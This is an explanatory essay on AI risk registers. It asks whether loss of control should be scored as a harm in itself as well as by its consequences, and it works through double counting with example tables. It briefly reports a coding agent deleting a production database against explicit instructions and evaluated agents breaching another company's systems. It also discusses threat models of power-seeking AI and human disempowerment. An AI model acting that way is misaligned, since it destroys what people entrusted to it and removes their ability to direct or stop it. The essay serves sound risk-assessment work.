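# Double counting when AI severity scales score loss of control both as a harm in itself and by its consequences

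## Risk registers, severity scores and loss of control

A risk register is a table of things that could go wrong. Each row lists a possible event with a likelihood score, a severity score and an owner, the person responsible for it. Likelihood is how probable the event is over some period. Severity is how bad the event would be if it happened. A large asteroid strike, for example, has a very high severity and a very low likelihood. Organisations in many industries keep risk registers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, lists them among the tools for governing AI risk.

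Loss of control over an AI system is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. It is awkward to enter in a risk register because an assessor can score it as bad in itself, as something that makes later damage more likely, or as both. Scoring both is legitimate as long as the first score leaves out the damage counted in the second. If both scores include the same expected damage, the assessor is double counting. The total severity is then too high, and loss of control may rank above risks that are in fact worse.

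### From two scores to a level of risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Assessors assign severity scores during analysis, when they work out the likelihood and consequences of each risk. During evaluation, they compare the results with criteria the organisation set during planning and decide whether to accept or reduce each risk. A wrong severity score therefore causes harm during evaluation, when someone uses the ranking to allocate money and engineers.

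The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity scores is to multiply them. If an event has a 5% chance of happening within a year and would do 200 units of harm, its level of risk is 0.05 × 200 = 10 units a year. Many organisations prefer a coarser tool called a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as "medium" or "high". Some AI developers include basic matrices in their published safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

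The levels in a matrix are often numbered from 1 to 5, but they form an ordinal scale, so they can't meaningfully be added or multiplied. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but the scale doesn't specify whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. If level 2 stands for ten deaths and level 4 for ten thousand, two events at level 2 cause twenty deaths, and adding their scores to get 4 overstates the deaths by a factor of five hundred. Whether two scores for loss of control add up correctly has a clear answer only on a scale where the distances between levels are defined.

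Ziosi and colleagues compare two standard definitions of "risk". ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which may be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If an organisation counts keeping control of its AI systems among its objectives, it can record a loss of control as a consequence under ISO 31000 without asking whether anyone is harmed, but under Guide 51 it has to name the harm.

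### Hazards, events and losses

Safety engineers distinguish more strictly between a dangerous situation and the harm it can lead to. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within its safe bounds. In Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders", such as a life, property, a clean environment, a mission or a secret. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss if the system's environment is bad enough.

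A nuclear power station illustrates the difference between a hazard and a loss. The release of radioactive material is the hazard. Whether anyone dies also depends on how close the nearest city is and on the wind, which the plant's engineers cannot control. Similarly, a chemical plant may release a toxic cloud that the weather carries away from everyone. The release is still a hazard, even though no loss follows.

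A hazard must also be a state that the designers want to prevent. An aircraft in flight can crash, but flight is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly. Similarly, an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser, may need a company's passwords to do its job. Its access to them is then not a hazard, but access by an agent that nobody can stop is a hazard.

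Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to AI. Their losses are outcomes in the world, from economic collapse to extinction, and their hazards are states inside the system that can lead there. They report that the more common view in the literature ties loss of control to the hazard, though some authors regard it as a harm in its own right. On the common view the chain for an AI agent has four links:

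- The agent slips out of its operator's control. A risk register would name this event.
- The agent runs on with nobody able to stop it. This state is the hazard.
- It reaches something it can damage, say a hospital's network.
- Patients come to harm, which is the loss.

Other documents divide the causal chain at a different point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard in its glossary as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, so the escape itself would count as one.

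STPA keeps hazards and losses in separate lists. Each hazard is followed by the bracketed numbers of the losses it can lead to. A release from a nuclear plant, for example, is linked to loss of life, loss of mission, environmental loss and loss of power generation. Analysts rank the losses and prioritize each hazard according to the losses it can lead to. Hazards have no severity of their own, which leaves little room for counting the same damage twice. Double counting is still possible, because a loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, and they could list loss of control itself. A typical risk register lacks this separation. It has one list of events with one severity score for each, so an assessor who enters "agent escapes control" must decide how much of what might happen afterwards to include in the score.

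### Two official definitions

The assessor must also decide what counts as a loss of control, and official documents define it differently. The EU's definition is in a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also from the Commission, lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must consider and defines it as "risks from" people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model.

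This wording does not require the loss to last. The chapter mentions irreversibility only as one of six characteristics that can contribute to making a risk systemic. The phrase "risks from" could mean that only the damage after a loss of control counts, or that the loss of control counts along with it. Readers in doubt are to interpret the list of risks in light of the probability and severity of harm, but an assessor could take this instruction to support either reading.

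The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition. AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Its glossary instead says "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same phrase. The two wordings differ when recovery is possible but extremely costly. If a government could end an incident by switching off half the world's data centres, the incident would meet the first wording but not the second, because there would be a clear path to regaining control. This distinction matters a good deal for planning a response, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on the difference between costly and impossible recovery.

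Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on how easily control is regained. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, discuss such a case in comparing the EU's definition with the one in the previous edition of the international report. A coding system wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The case meets the EU's definition because the user could not reliably direct the system, but it falls outside the international report's because regaining control was simple.

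Usage has not settled since. The newest official wording is in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body. It describes loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This is close to the EU's wording, and it sets no condition about recovery. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) take the developer's point of view and say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does.

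These differences in definition affect the severity score. If a definition requires that control be hard or impossible to regain, the label itself implies a lasting loss, and an agent that nobody can recall has more time to do damage. Two assessors using different definitions could therefore score "loss of control" differently even if they agree on the facts. The EU's wording is easier to score with because an entry can record separately whether people lost control and whether they regained it.

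### Three entries

An invented register with three entries illustrates the arithmetic. Its assessor measures severity in harm points that can be added and weighted by probability, so 20 points are exactly twice as bad as 10, and a 2% chance of 1,000 points counts as much as a certain 20 points. All three events are assumed to be equally likely, say 5% within a year, so that the ranking depends on severity alone and not on disputed likelihoods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention.

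In entry A, an agent leaves its operator's control and the operator never recovers it. Something like the start of this scenario happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People stopped that incident, unlike the one in entry A. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that it had combined, outside the laboratory, a misaligned goal, the means to pursue it, and an environment that allowed the agents to do so.

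The severity of A has two parts. The intrinsic component is the score for the loss of control itself, on the supposition that no further damage follows, and the assessor puts it at 10 points. The consequence component covers the later damage that the loss of control makes more likely. To find it, the assessor takes each kind of damage, multiplies the rise in its probability by its size, and adds up the results. Entry A involves only one kind, worth 1,000 points, whose probability rises from 0 to 2%:

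(0.02 − 0) × 1,000 = 20 points

The correct severity of A is therefore 10 + 20 = 30.

The consequence component counts only how much the loss of control raises the probability of the damage. If the same damage were 1% likely even with the agent under control, the component would be (0.02 − 0.01) × 1,000 = 10 points. The 5% in the likelihood column is the chance that the agent escapes control within the year, and the 2% is the chance of the damage once it has. The chance that both happen is 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a thousand.

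Entry B is a system that fails while under full control, as a payment system might fail on a busy day. Its operators can shut it down at any time, but the failure does 40 points of damage before they do. Because no control is lost, there is no intrinsic component to score, and the severity is 40.

Entry C is a harmless case, in which an agent has escaped its operator's control, as in A, but is inside a sealed network where it can do no further damage. The example stipulates that nobody regains control, though in practice somebody would probably shut the agent down. The assessor gives C the same 10 points as A for the loss of control and none for consequences. Some would say that C deserves no points at all, since nobody is any worse off. In STPA terms, A and C share a hazard and differ in their environment. Real deployments differ in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*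 names three features of a deployment that bear on the severity of a loss of control: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do.

| Entry | Event | Intrinsic component | Consequence component | Other damage | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent escapes control and stays at large | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| B | System under full control fails | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
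| C | Agent escapes control in a sealed network | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At a likelihood of 5%, the levels of risk are 2 points a year for B, 1.5 for A and 0.5 for C. The order is the same at any other likelihood the three entries share. If all the repairs cost the same and work equally well, an organisation that can afford only one should repair B. The assessor has every number needed to reach that answer, but could still score A above B.

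## Whether losing control is a harm in itself

If a loss of control is bad only because of the damage it leads to, the intrinsic component is always zero. Entry A then has a severity of 20 instead of 30, and entry C has a severity of zero. Double counting cannot arise, because the assessor has no second score in which to count the damage again.

### Loss of control as a psychological harm

Francesca Gomez argued that it does in an October 2025 post, *We need a harm severity impact scale for loss of control*. Barrett and colleagues, who thank Gomez for sharing her views with them, describe the position briefly. Loss of control belongs on the list of harms beside financial loss and loss of life. Losing control over an AI system is a psychological harm, and people should prevent it whatever else follows. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

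1. Damage to people's minds is a harm.
2. People who lose control of an AI system suffer such damage.
3. They suffer it even if nothing else goes wrong.

Safety engineers have traditionally counted only physical harm to people, property and the environment, though few people would deny that mental damage is also a harm. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, argue for adding psychological harm, partly because of the evidence about social media. They would leave out systemic harms, which they think current safety methods cannot handle. Calling loss of control a psychological harm therefore has a practical advantage, because engineers might accept that category.

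Whether people suffer such damage depends on what they believe about their control, while a risk register records whether they actually have it. An operator who doesn't know that the off switch has failed feels no distress, but one who wrongly believes that an agent has escaped may be terrified. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) mentions anecdotal reports of users who have come to rely on AI assistants to function from day to day, and a person could find such dependence comfortable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologist Ellen Skinner's distinction between objective control, subjective control and the experience of control.

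A worse problem with calling the harm psychological is that distress is a result of losing control, so it belongs in the consequence component with every other result. Even if Gomez is right about the distress, the intrinsic component is still empty. Suppose an escape gives the operator's staff a 50% chance of distress worth 20 points. The assessor should add 0.5 × 20 = 10 points to the consequence component. Another 10 points for "psychological harm in itself" would count the same distress twice.

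Loss of autonomy, the ability to run one's own life, is a better candidate for a harm in itself. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists effects on personal decision-making and freedom separately from effects on mental health. On that division, someone could lose autonomy without noticing or feeling any worse.

### The argument from self-government

The argument from autonomy also has three premises:

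1. People have a claim to direct what affects them.
2. An AI system that affects people, and that nobody can direct, modify or shut down, deprives them of that direction.
3. Losing it makes people worse off, whatever the results.

The claim to direct one's own affairs is familiar from politics. The people of a colony may object to foreign rule even when their administrators are honest and capable, and better administration doesn't answer the objection. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a similar point in *Republicanism* (1997) about a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could whenever he liked. Pettit holds that this power is enough to make the slave unfree. An AI system that nobody can stop could be in the master's position.

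The argument covers only systems that affect people, so it fits entry C poorly. The agent in the sealed network affects nobody except its operator, who has lost the use of a tool. The argument would fit a system that decides welfare claims or runs a power grid much better, even if that system never made a mistake.

An act can also wrong people without making them worse off. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into a house while the owner is out, takes a nap in the bed and leaves no trace. The owner has suffered no damage and may never find out, but the stranger has still wronged him. Loss of control might likewise wrong people without harming them.

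Whether losing control gets any points as a wrong in itself depends on how the register defines risk. It could count under ISO 31000 if people's say over their own affairs is one of the organisation's objectives, but not under Guide 51.

### The argument from safety engineering

The more common view, which Barrett and colleagues contrast with Gomez's, is that loss of control is a hazard and not a harm. The reasoning is roughly this:

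1. A harm is damage to something that stakeholders value, or a cost to them.
2. A loss of control is a state from which such damage may or may not follow.
3. A state that can pass without damage is not itself damage.

Chin and colleagues also hold that losing control does not automatically bring adverse consequences. In their examples, a thermostat breaks but the occupants don't necessarily freeze, and a truck driver skids on a wet road, recovers and arrives safely. They add that a person in a coma cannot set goals but does not automatically suffer harm. The coma example is less convincing, because many people would consider a month in a coma a serious loss even if the patient woke up in perfect health.

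Treating loss of control purely as a hazard assumes that it can happen without causing damage. That is true only if stakeholders do not value control itself, which is the point in dispute. This cannot be settled with STPA, because stakeholders themselves decide which losses to list. The approach is a sensible rule for counting harms, but it gives no reason to think that control has no value of its own.

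An opponent of Gomez needs to explain why people mind losing control even when nothing bad follows. One explanation is that control is nearly always useful, so people come to want it out of habit, as a miser comes to want money he will never spend.

### Four claims about control

Arguments about the value of control often run together four different claims:

- Control is good for its own sake. Losing it is bad even for someone who loses nothing else.
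- Control is part of something good for its own sake, such as autonomy.
- Control is useful, because people who have it can prevent damage and correct mistakes.
- Exposure to risk is bad, even when the danger passes.

Only the claims about control's own value and about autonomy support scoring loss of control as a harm in itself. The usefulness of control belongs in the consequence component. Philosophers disagree about whether exposure to risk is a harm, but if it is, people living below an unstable cliff suffer it too, so it is not specific to loss of control.

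Control over other people is a problem for the claim that control is good for its own sake. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who observes that self-control is usually good while control over others, as in slavery, is not. If all control were good in itself, freeing a slave would destroy something of value, the owner's control, even though the slave's freedom was worth far more. Hardly anyone believes that the owner's control was valuable in itself. A defender could restrict the claim to control over one's own life, but it would then be almost the same as the claim about autonomy.

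The four claims lead to different conclusions about three test cases. In the first, an agent escapes its operator's control inside a sealed network, as in entry C. In the second, people knowingly hand control to an AI system. In the third, an AI system takes control without permission and then governs well.

| Claim | Agent in a sealed network | Control willingly handed over | Control lost to a good ruler |
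|---|---|---|---|
| Control is good for its own sake | Bad | Bad, though perhaps worth it | Bad, though perhaps worth it |
| Control is part of autonomy | Little or no loss | No loss if the choice is informed and reversible | Bad |
| Control is useful | No loss | Depends on the results | No loss, perhaps a gain |
| Exposure to risk is bad | No loss | Depends on the danger | No loss if good government is certain |

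### Moore's isolation test

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing is good in itself by imagining it existing alone and judging whether its existence would be good. His best-known example is a pair of worlds that nobody will ever see, one beautiful and the other filthy. Moore thought it better for the beautiful world to exist, and inferred that beauty has some value apart from anyone's enjoyment of it.

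Control cannot exist without someone who controls and something to be controlled, so a workable version of the test compares two cases that differ only in whether people have control. Suppose two identical agents run in two identical sealed networks for a year, until the electricity contract ends and both stop. One agent has a working off switch that nobody ever presses, and the other has a broken one. If the case with the broken switch is worse, the difference is the value of control itself.

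Moore also held that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. He thought that a beautiful object and bare consciousness are each worth little alone, but that a person's appreciation of the object is worth a great deal. Control could work the same way. An off switch on a sealed agent may be worth nothing, while control over one's own work, home and government is a large part of a good life. If the two sealed networks turn out equally good, this counts against the claim that control is good for its own sake, but not against the claim about autonomy.

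Many people will feel that the dead switch is worse. The main objection to the test is that this feeling may still be a response to danger. People can accept for the sake of argument that the network is sealed and still react as if it might leak. They have some reason to, since the agents that breached Hugging Face in 2026 were under evaluation at the time. If an assessor keeps a 1% doubt about the seal and assumes that a leak would do the full 1,000 points of damage, the expected damage is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points, which is entry C's entire score. The assessor might sincerely believe that those 10 points were for the loss of control alone.

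The objection makes the feeling poor evidence, but it doesn't prove that control has no value of its own. Someone could be reacting to the danger and still be right about the switch. Rewording the question may help, but it would be more direct to test a case in which losing control makes people safer, because fear of danger would then favor losing it.

### Control lost to a good ruler

Suppose an AI system takes over a country against the will of its people and then governs well. Nobody can direct, modify or shut down the system, but fewer people die in hospitals and on the roads, and everyone is richer. Suppose also that these gains will last. Since the danger has fallen, a person who still objects is probably objecting to the loss of control itself. They may also doubt that the gains would last, because rulers whom nobody can remove have a bad record.

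Published scenarios rarely separate the loss of control from its bad results. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes an extreme outcome in which an AI-run state is efficient by some measures but has abandoned human interests, and its citizens struggle to keep basic autonomy and dignity. Most readers will find this appalling, but they may be reacting to the loss of control, to its results, or to both.

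*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closer to a clean test of whether losing control is a harm in itself. It describes an outcome in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. The paper treats this as an existential concern only when people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. Permanence matters whether control is valued for its usefulness or for its own sake, because a society that can never revise its arrangements permanently loses both the ability to correct its mistakes and its autonomy.

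The definition of control in Chin and colleagues shows that the good ruler example covers two different cases. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably, provided that the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whether or not anyone wants it. If an AI system makes people prosperous regardless of what they ask for, then by this definition they do not control their prosperity.

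But the system might carry out whatever goals people set. People would then control their own affairs, even though they couldn't switch the system off. Chin and colleagues explicitly allow that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The argument from self-government is much weaker in this case, although Pettit would presumably still worry about a system that could stop obeying at any time.

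### Control willingly handed over

A patient under anaesthetic gives up control to the surgeon, but few people would call this a harm that the operation must make up for. If control were good for its own sake, losing it would be such a harm, however small. The claim that autonomy is good for its own sake explains the case better, because choosing a surgeon is a way of running one's own life.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on the work of Kulveit and colleagues, argues that it could be very good to hand decisions to aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what people want. It says that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that better decisions could increase their effective control of the situation, and that refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. These arguments all concern results, and someone who cares about autonomy could accept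 them as long as people choose the handover and can reverse it.

A handover that nobody can reverse is harder to judge. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom does not include selling himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose. Later generations would also live under the system without having agreed to it. A permanent handover might therefore be harmless to the people who voted for it but deprive their grandchildren of self-government. An assessor would need to record which of the people affected had consented.

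### From disempowerment to catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers humanity as a whole losing control. His argument has six steps, each a claim about what will be true by 2070: (1) it becomes possible to build powerful AI agents that plan; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; (4) some of the unsafe ones seek power on a large scale; (5) this permanently disempowers nearly all humans; and (6) the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

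Carlsmith gives the last step a probability of 95% if the others hold, and adds that he hasn't thought about it very much. Multiplying all six probabilities gives 5.1%, and leaving out the last would give 5.4%, so it barely affects his overall estimate. (In 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%.) But the last step is the important one for a severity score, because it is the step from losing power to catastrophe.

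Carlsmith's step from disempowerment to existential catastrophe seems to depend on the consequences of disempowerment, though it may look like a claim that disempowerment is bad in itself. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. He also accepts that someone who is optimistic about what AI systems would do with their power should expect a much smaller loss. If disempowerment were catastrophic in itself, this optimism would make no difference.

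Carlsmith rejects the simplest version of the optimistic idea that all sufficiently intelligent systems will come to share the right goals. He points out that a program built to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even after it learns what people mean by "good". He finds other possibilities harder to assess, such as AI systems that cooperate for strategic reasons or are themselves conscious and happy. His 95% is therefore mainly a judgement about results, and an assessor who cited it to justify a large intrinsic component would be counting harm from those results as harm from the loss of control itself.

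Part of his concern is closer to autonomy, because he worries about AI systems forcing disempowerment on people. He writes that sharing power with AI might be the right course, but that people should choose it deliberately and with full knowledge. He denies that humans have "some deep right to power" over the AI systems they build, some of which may deserve moral concern. He wants people to keep control until they understand the options well enough to choose wisely, which makes control valuable mostly as a means to a good choice.

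Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists several ways to deny the last step. Perhaps the world is no better for containing happy people who would otherwise never have existed. Perhaps humanity's descendants would suffer, or its posthuman successors would be wiser and more numerous. These replies all concern a future without humanity, so they have little bearing on people who live on without power. Thorstad doesn't rely on them, and mainly disputes that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

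In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what disempowerment means. Chin and colleagues summarise his answer as three mechanisms. AI systems may dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. These need not occur together. For example, the subjects of a good AI ruler are dominated and disenfranchised but still get most of what they want. Someone who cares only about results would object to incapacitation but might not mind the other two. The argument from self-government, however, concerns domination and disenfranchisement. The 95% figure is therefore hard to interpret until an assessor says which kind of disempowerment it covers.

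### Whose control, and over what

A company's loss of control over a software agent is different from a species' loss of control over its future. Chin and colleagues argue that any claim about control must specify who has it and at what level. In one of their examples, a truck driver steals the cargo he is supposed to deliver, so the driver is in control but the company is not. In another, a driver loses control of a truck, but the company sends a replacement and the goods still arrive, so control is lost only at the level of the truck.

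Humanity is an unusual case because it has no central authority and no explicit goals. Its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people and their institutions. Chin and colleagues think humanity could lose control gradually, through many local, seemingly reasonable decisions to delegate, and that in extreme cases the loss could be irreversible. People would then lose the ability to set goals as well as to achieve them.

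The argument from self-government implies that the intrinsic component should be large when people lose their say over how they live and small when a company loses a tool. In the invented register, this makes the 10 points for entry A easier to defend than the 10 points for entry C, because A's agent is at large among people who cannot stop it, while C's agent affects nobody. An assessor who wants to find A's intrinsic component should therefore imagine a case in which A's agent stays at large, people still cannot stop it, and no damage ever follows, rather than use C as a substitute.

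## What double counting is and when adding the two scores is correct

An assessor who accepts the argument from self-government has two amounts to add for entry A, the escaped agent: 10 points for the loss of control itself and 20 for the later damage. With I for the intrinsic component and C for the consequence component, the correct total is

severity = I + C

where C is a sum over kinds of damage:

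C = Σ (probability after the loss − probability without it) × size

If the escape in entry A also raised the chance of a 200-point data leak from 5% to 10%, the leak would add (0.10 − 0.05) × 200 = 10 points, and component C would be 30. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, likewise counts only the harm that a failure adds to a stated baseline.

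Adding I and C makes sense only if both are in the same unit and nothing in I is also in C. Srivastava would object to using a single unit. *R-BED* puts "dignity and autonomy" in a separate category from physical safety and financial loss, and Srivastava declines to convert non-monetary harms into money and add them to financial losses. Keeping the scores separate avoids a false total, but people who see two columns of scores may add them anyway. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials who compare options on several criteria, calls adding across a table in this way a common and often subconscious mistake.

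### The inflation factor

Double counting occurs when a rater puts part of C into the score for I. Call that part k, the leakage, where k = 0 means none of C and k = 1 means all of it. The rater then reports I + kC as the intrinsic score, and the total becomes

I + kC + C

Dividing this by the correct total, I + C, gives the inflation factor:

1 + kC / (I + C)

For entry A, complete leakage gives 10 + 20 + 20 = 50 points instead of 30, an inflation factor of 1.67. Entry B, the system that fails under full control, stays at 40 because it has no intrinsic score for the damage to leak into. A scores higher than B when 30 + 20k > 40, or k > 0.5.

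| Leakage (k) | Intrinsic score reported for A | Total for A | Inflation factor | A compared with B (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 1 | Below |
| 0.25 | 15 | 35 | 1.17 | Below |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 1.33 | Equal |
| 0.75 | 25 | 45 | 1.5 | Above |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 1.67 | Above |

Double counting inflates the total by the largest factor when the true intrinsic score is zero. A rater who thinks control has no value of its own, but enters expected damage in the intrinsic column, can double the total. If the true intrinsic score is 90 and the consequence score is 10, counting all of the consequences twice only raises the total from 100 to 110.

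A factor of at most two is small next to some other uncertainties in a risk register. If the chance of damage in entry A were 0.2% instead of 2%, C would fall from 20 points to 2. But an assessor may get a probability wrong in either direction, whereas leakage of expected damage always raises the score, and only for entries that involve a loss of control. Averaging the scores of more raters won't remove this error if they all make it.

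### When inflation changes a decision

Inflation matters when someone compares entries that it affects to different degrees. With complete leakage, an organisation that can make only one repair would choose A over B and prevent 30 points of harm instead of 40.

Leakage can also reorder entries that all involve loss of control. Suppose a system that decides welfare claims escapes its operators' control but works well, so that I is 30 and C is 5. Its correct severity is 35, above A's 30. With complete leakage in both entries, the welfare system scores 40 and A scores 50. A ranks higher once k passes one third. Leakage therefore raises entries whose harm is mostly in the consequences relative to those where people mainly lose their say.

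Inflated scores can change decisions based on fixed thresholds even if the register has only one entry. If a company's rules require it to halt any project with a risk above 45 points of severity, A should continue, but an inflated score would halt it. Inflation also distorts comparisons between a risk and the cost of removing it. At a likelihood of 5%, A's level of risk is 1.5 points a year, but complete leakage raises it to 2.5. A repair that costs the equivalent of 2 points a year would then look worthwhile when it isn't.

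If double counting multiplied every entry's score by the same factor, it would not change the ranking or a budget that the organisation divides in proportion to the scores. This rarely happens, because every entry would need the same value of kC / (I + C), and any entry without a loss of control has a factor of 1.

### How the same damage gets in twice

A rater can double count just by imagining what would follow a loss of control. An exercise in *Separability*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, shows why this is easy to do. Someone who can afford £600 a month in rent would presumably be glad to pay only £300, yet might not want to rent a £300 flat, likely because a flat that cheap probably has something wrong with it. The chapter distinguishes the value of a single feature, which ignores what a person believes will come with it, from overall utility, which takes those beliefs into account.

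The intrinsic component is like the value of the low rent alone. To score it, a rater has to set aside the belief that escaped agents tend to do damage. A rater who instead judges entry A as a whole will say 30, which is already the correct total, and the assessor will then add another 20. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues try to prevent this sort of error in environmental planning. Their questionnaire tells people rating one objective to ignore values that belong to the others.

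The same later damage may also have its own entry. Suppose somebody adds entry D, "escaped agent disrupts a hospital", for the damage that A already covers. Its likelihood is one in a thousand and its severity is 1,000, so its level of risk is 1 point a year, which entry A's 1.5 points already include. Each row looks reasonable on its own, but the four rows add up to 5 points a year when the organisation faces only 4.

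Looking for connections between risks can create such duplicates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors consider how different aspects of a system might interact and write a new entry whenever an interaction could enable or amplify harm. The new entry is supposed to cover risks beyond those they found by looking at each aspect alone. If an assessor has already included the amplified damage in an older entry and leaves it there, that damage is counted twice.

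Lists that mix causes with harms are another source of duplicates. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, point to a Microsoft taxonomy that classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, and to a 2023 paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch that lists security breaches beside monetary loss and reputational damage. These can reasonably be discussed together, but if a company turned the second list into scoring columns, its assessors might score a breach and then score the money lost through it. Srivastava's rule for financial amounts would prevent this by recording each amount once, where it has a price, and referring to it anywhere else it matters.

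Irreversibility is harder to handle because it can legitimately raise both components. People who lose their say for good lose more than people who lose it for a week, and an agent that stays at large for years has more chances to do damage. A rater double counts by raising I because of that extra damage. Suppose recapturing A's agent within a week would cut the chance of damage from 2% to 0.1%. C would then be 1 point instead of 20, so permanence accounts for 19 points of C. A rater who adds those 19 points to I because "this can never be undone" gets a total of 29 + 20 = 49, a leakage of 0.95.

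Definitions that rule out an easy recovery, like the one in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), can encourage this. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead measures severity, meaning how many people a scenario affects and how badly, separately from persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence includes how hard it is to prevent the AI system from taking further harmful actions. Separate measures are useful for planning a response, but adding them would count the continuing damage twice if the severity figure already covered everything the system went on to do.

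### Means and fundamental objectives

Decision analysts deal with this problem by separating fundamental objectives from means objectives. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) defines a fundamental objective as an end in itself for the decision at hand, and a means objective as one that helps achieve other objectives. In the paper's example, knowledge is a means objective for students who want it only because it will raise their salary, and a fundamental objective for students who enjoy having it.

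Analysts score options against fundamental objectives, because also scoring the means to those objectives would count the same achievement twice. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024) gives the example of a training centre. "Maximise training capacity" can be an objective, but "maximise number of trainers" should not be listed under it, since hiring trainers is only one way to increase capacity.

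The guide also recommends asking "why" repeatedly until the fundamental objectives emerge. For example, someone may answer that an agent should be kept under control so that it doesn't get into a hospital's network, and that this matters because patients could die. If every answer ends in damage of this kind, control is only a means, and the assessor should set I to zero. If someone also answers that people ought to have a say over the systems that govern them, control serves two ends, and the assessor can count the loss of self-government in I and the harm to patients in C.

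The *Multi-criteria analysis* manual has a good test for whether two criteria are really one. In its example, a drug company scores new compounds on commercial value and on medical need. This could be double counting because drugs for serious and widespread diseases tend to sell well. The manual suggests imagining two compounds with the same costs and earnings that differ only in that one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, it must value medical need for some reason besides money, such as its mission to extend life.

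The equivalent for loss of control is the earlier comparison of two agents. One has a working off switch and the other does not, but the expected damage is 20 points in each case. Anyone who thinks the agent without a working switch is worse, while expecting the same damage from both, has a reason to add an intrinsic component. The Department for Communities and Local Government concludes from the drug example that there is no objective way to judge double counting without knowing the organisation's values. Thirty points for entry A may therefore be right for a public body that includes self-government among its objectives, and 10 points too many for a company that only wants to avoid damage. Leakage is calculated the same way for both, but they disagree about the true value of I.

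### Correlation and preference independence

In the drug example, compounds that meet a great medical need also tend to make money, so the two scores are correlated. This correlation does not show that either score contains the other. Similarly, a powerful agent may take more decisions out of people's hands and also be able to do more damage. Its intrinsic and consequence components would then both be high, even if the rater had separated them perfectly.

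Marttunen and colleagues give three possible explanations for a strong positive correlation, with examples from water management:

- The criteria overlap, as the ecological quality of a lake overlaps with its water quality.
- One is a means to the other. Less phosphorus in a lake, for instance, means less excessive growth of algae.
- They have a common cause. Badly repaired sewers can both contaminate groundwater and break down.

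Overlap and a means-end relation are reasons to suspect double counting. A common cause is not, though it can also make the two scores correlate. An assessor who found a correlation of 0.9 between I and C across a whole register would therefore still have to ask the raters what they had included in each score.

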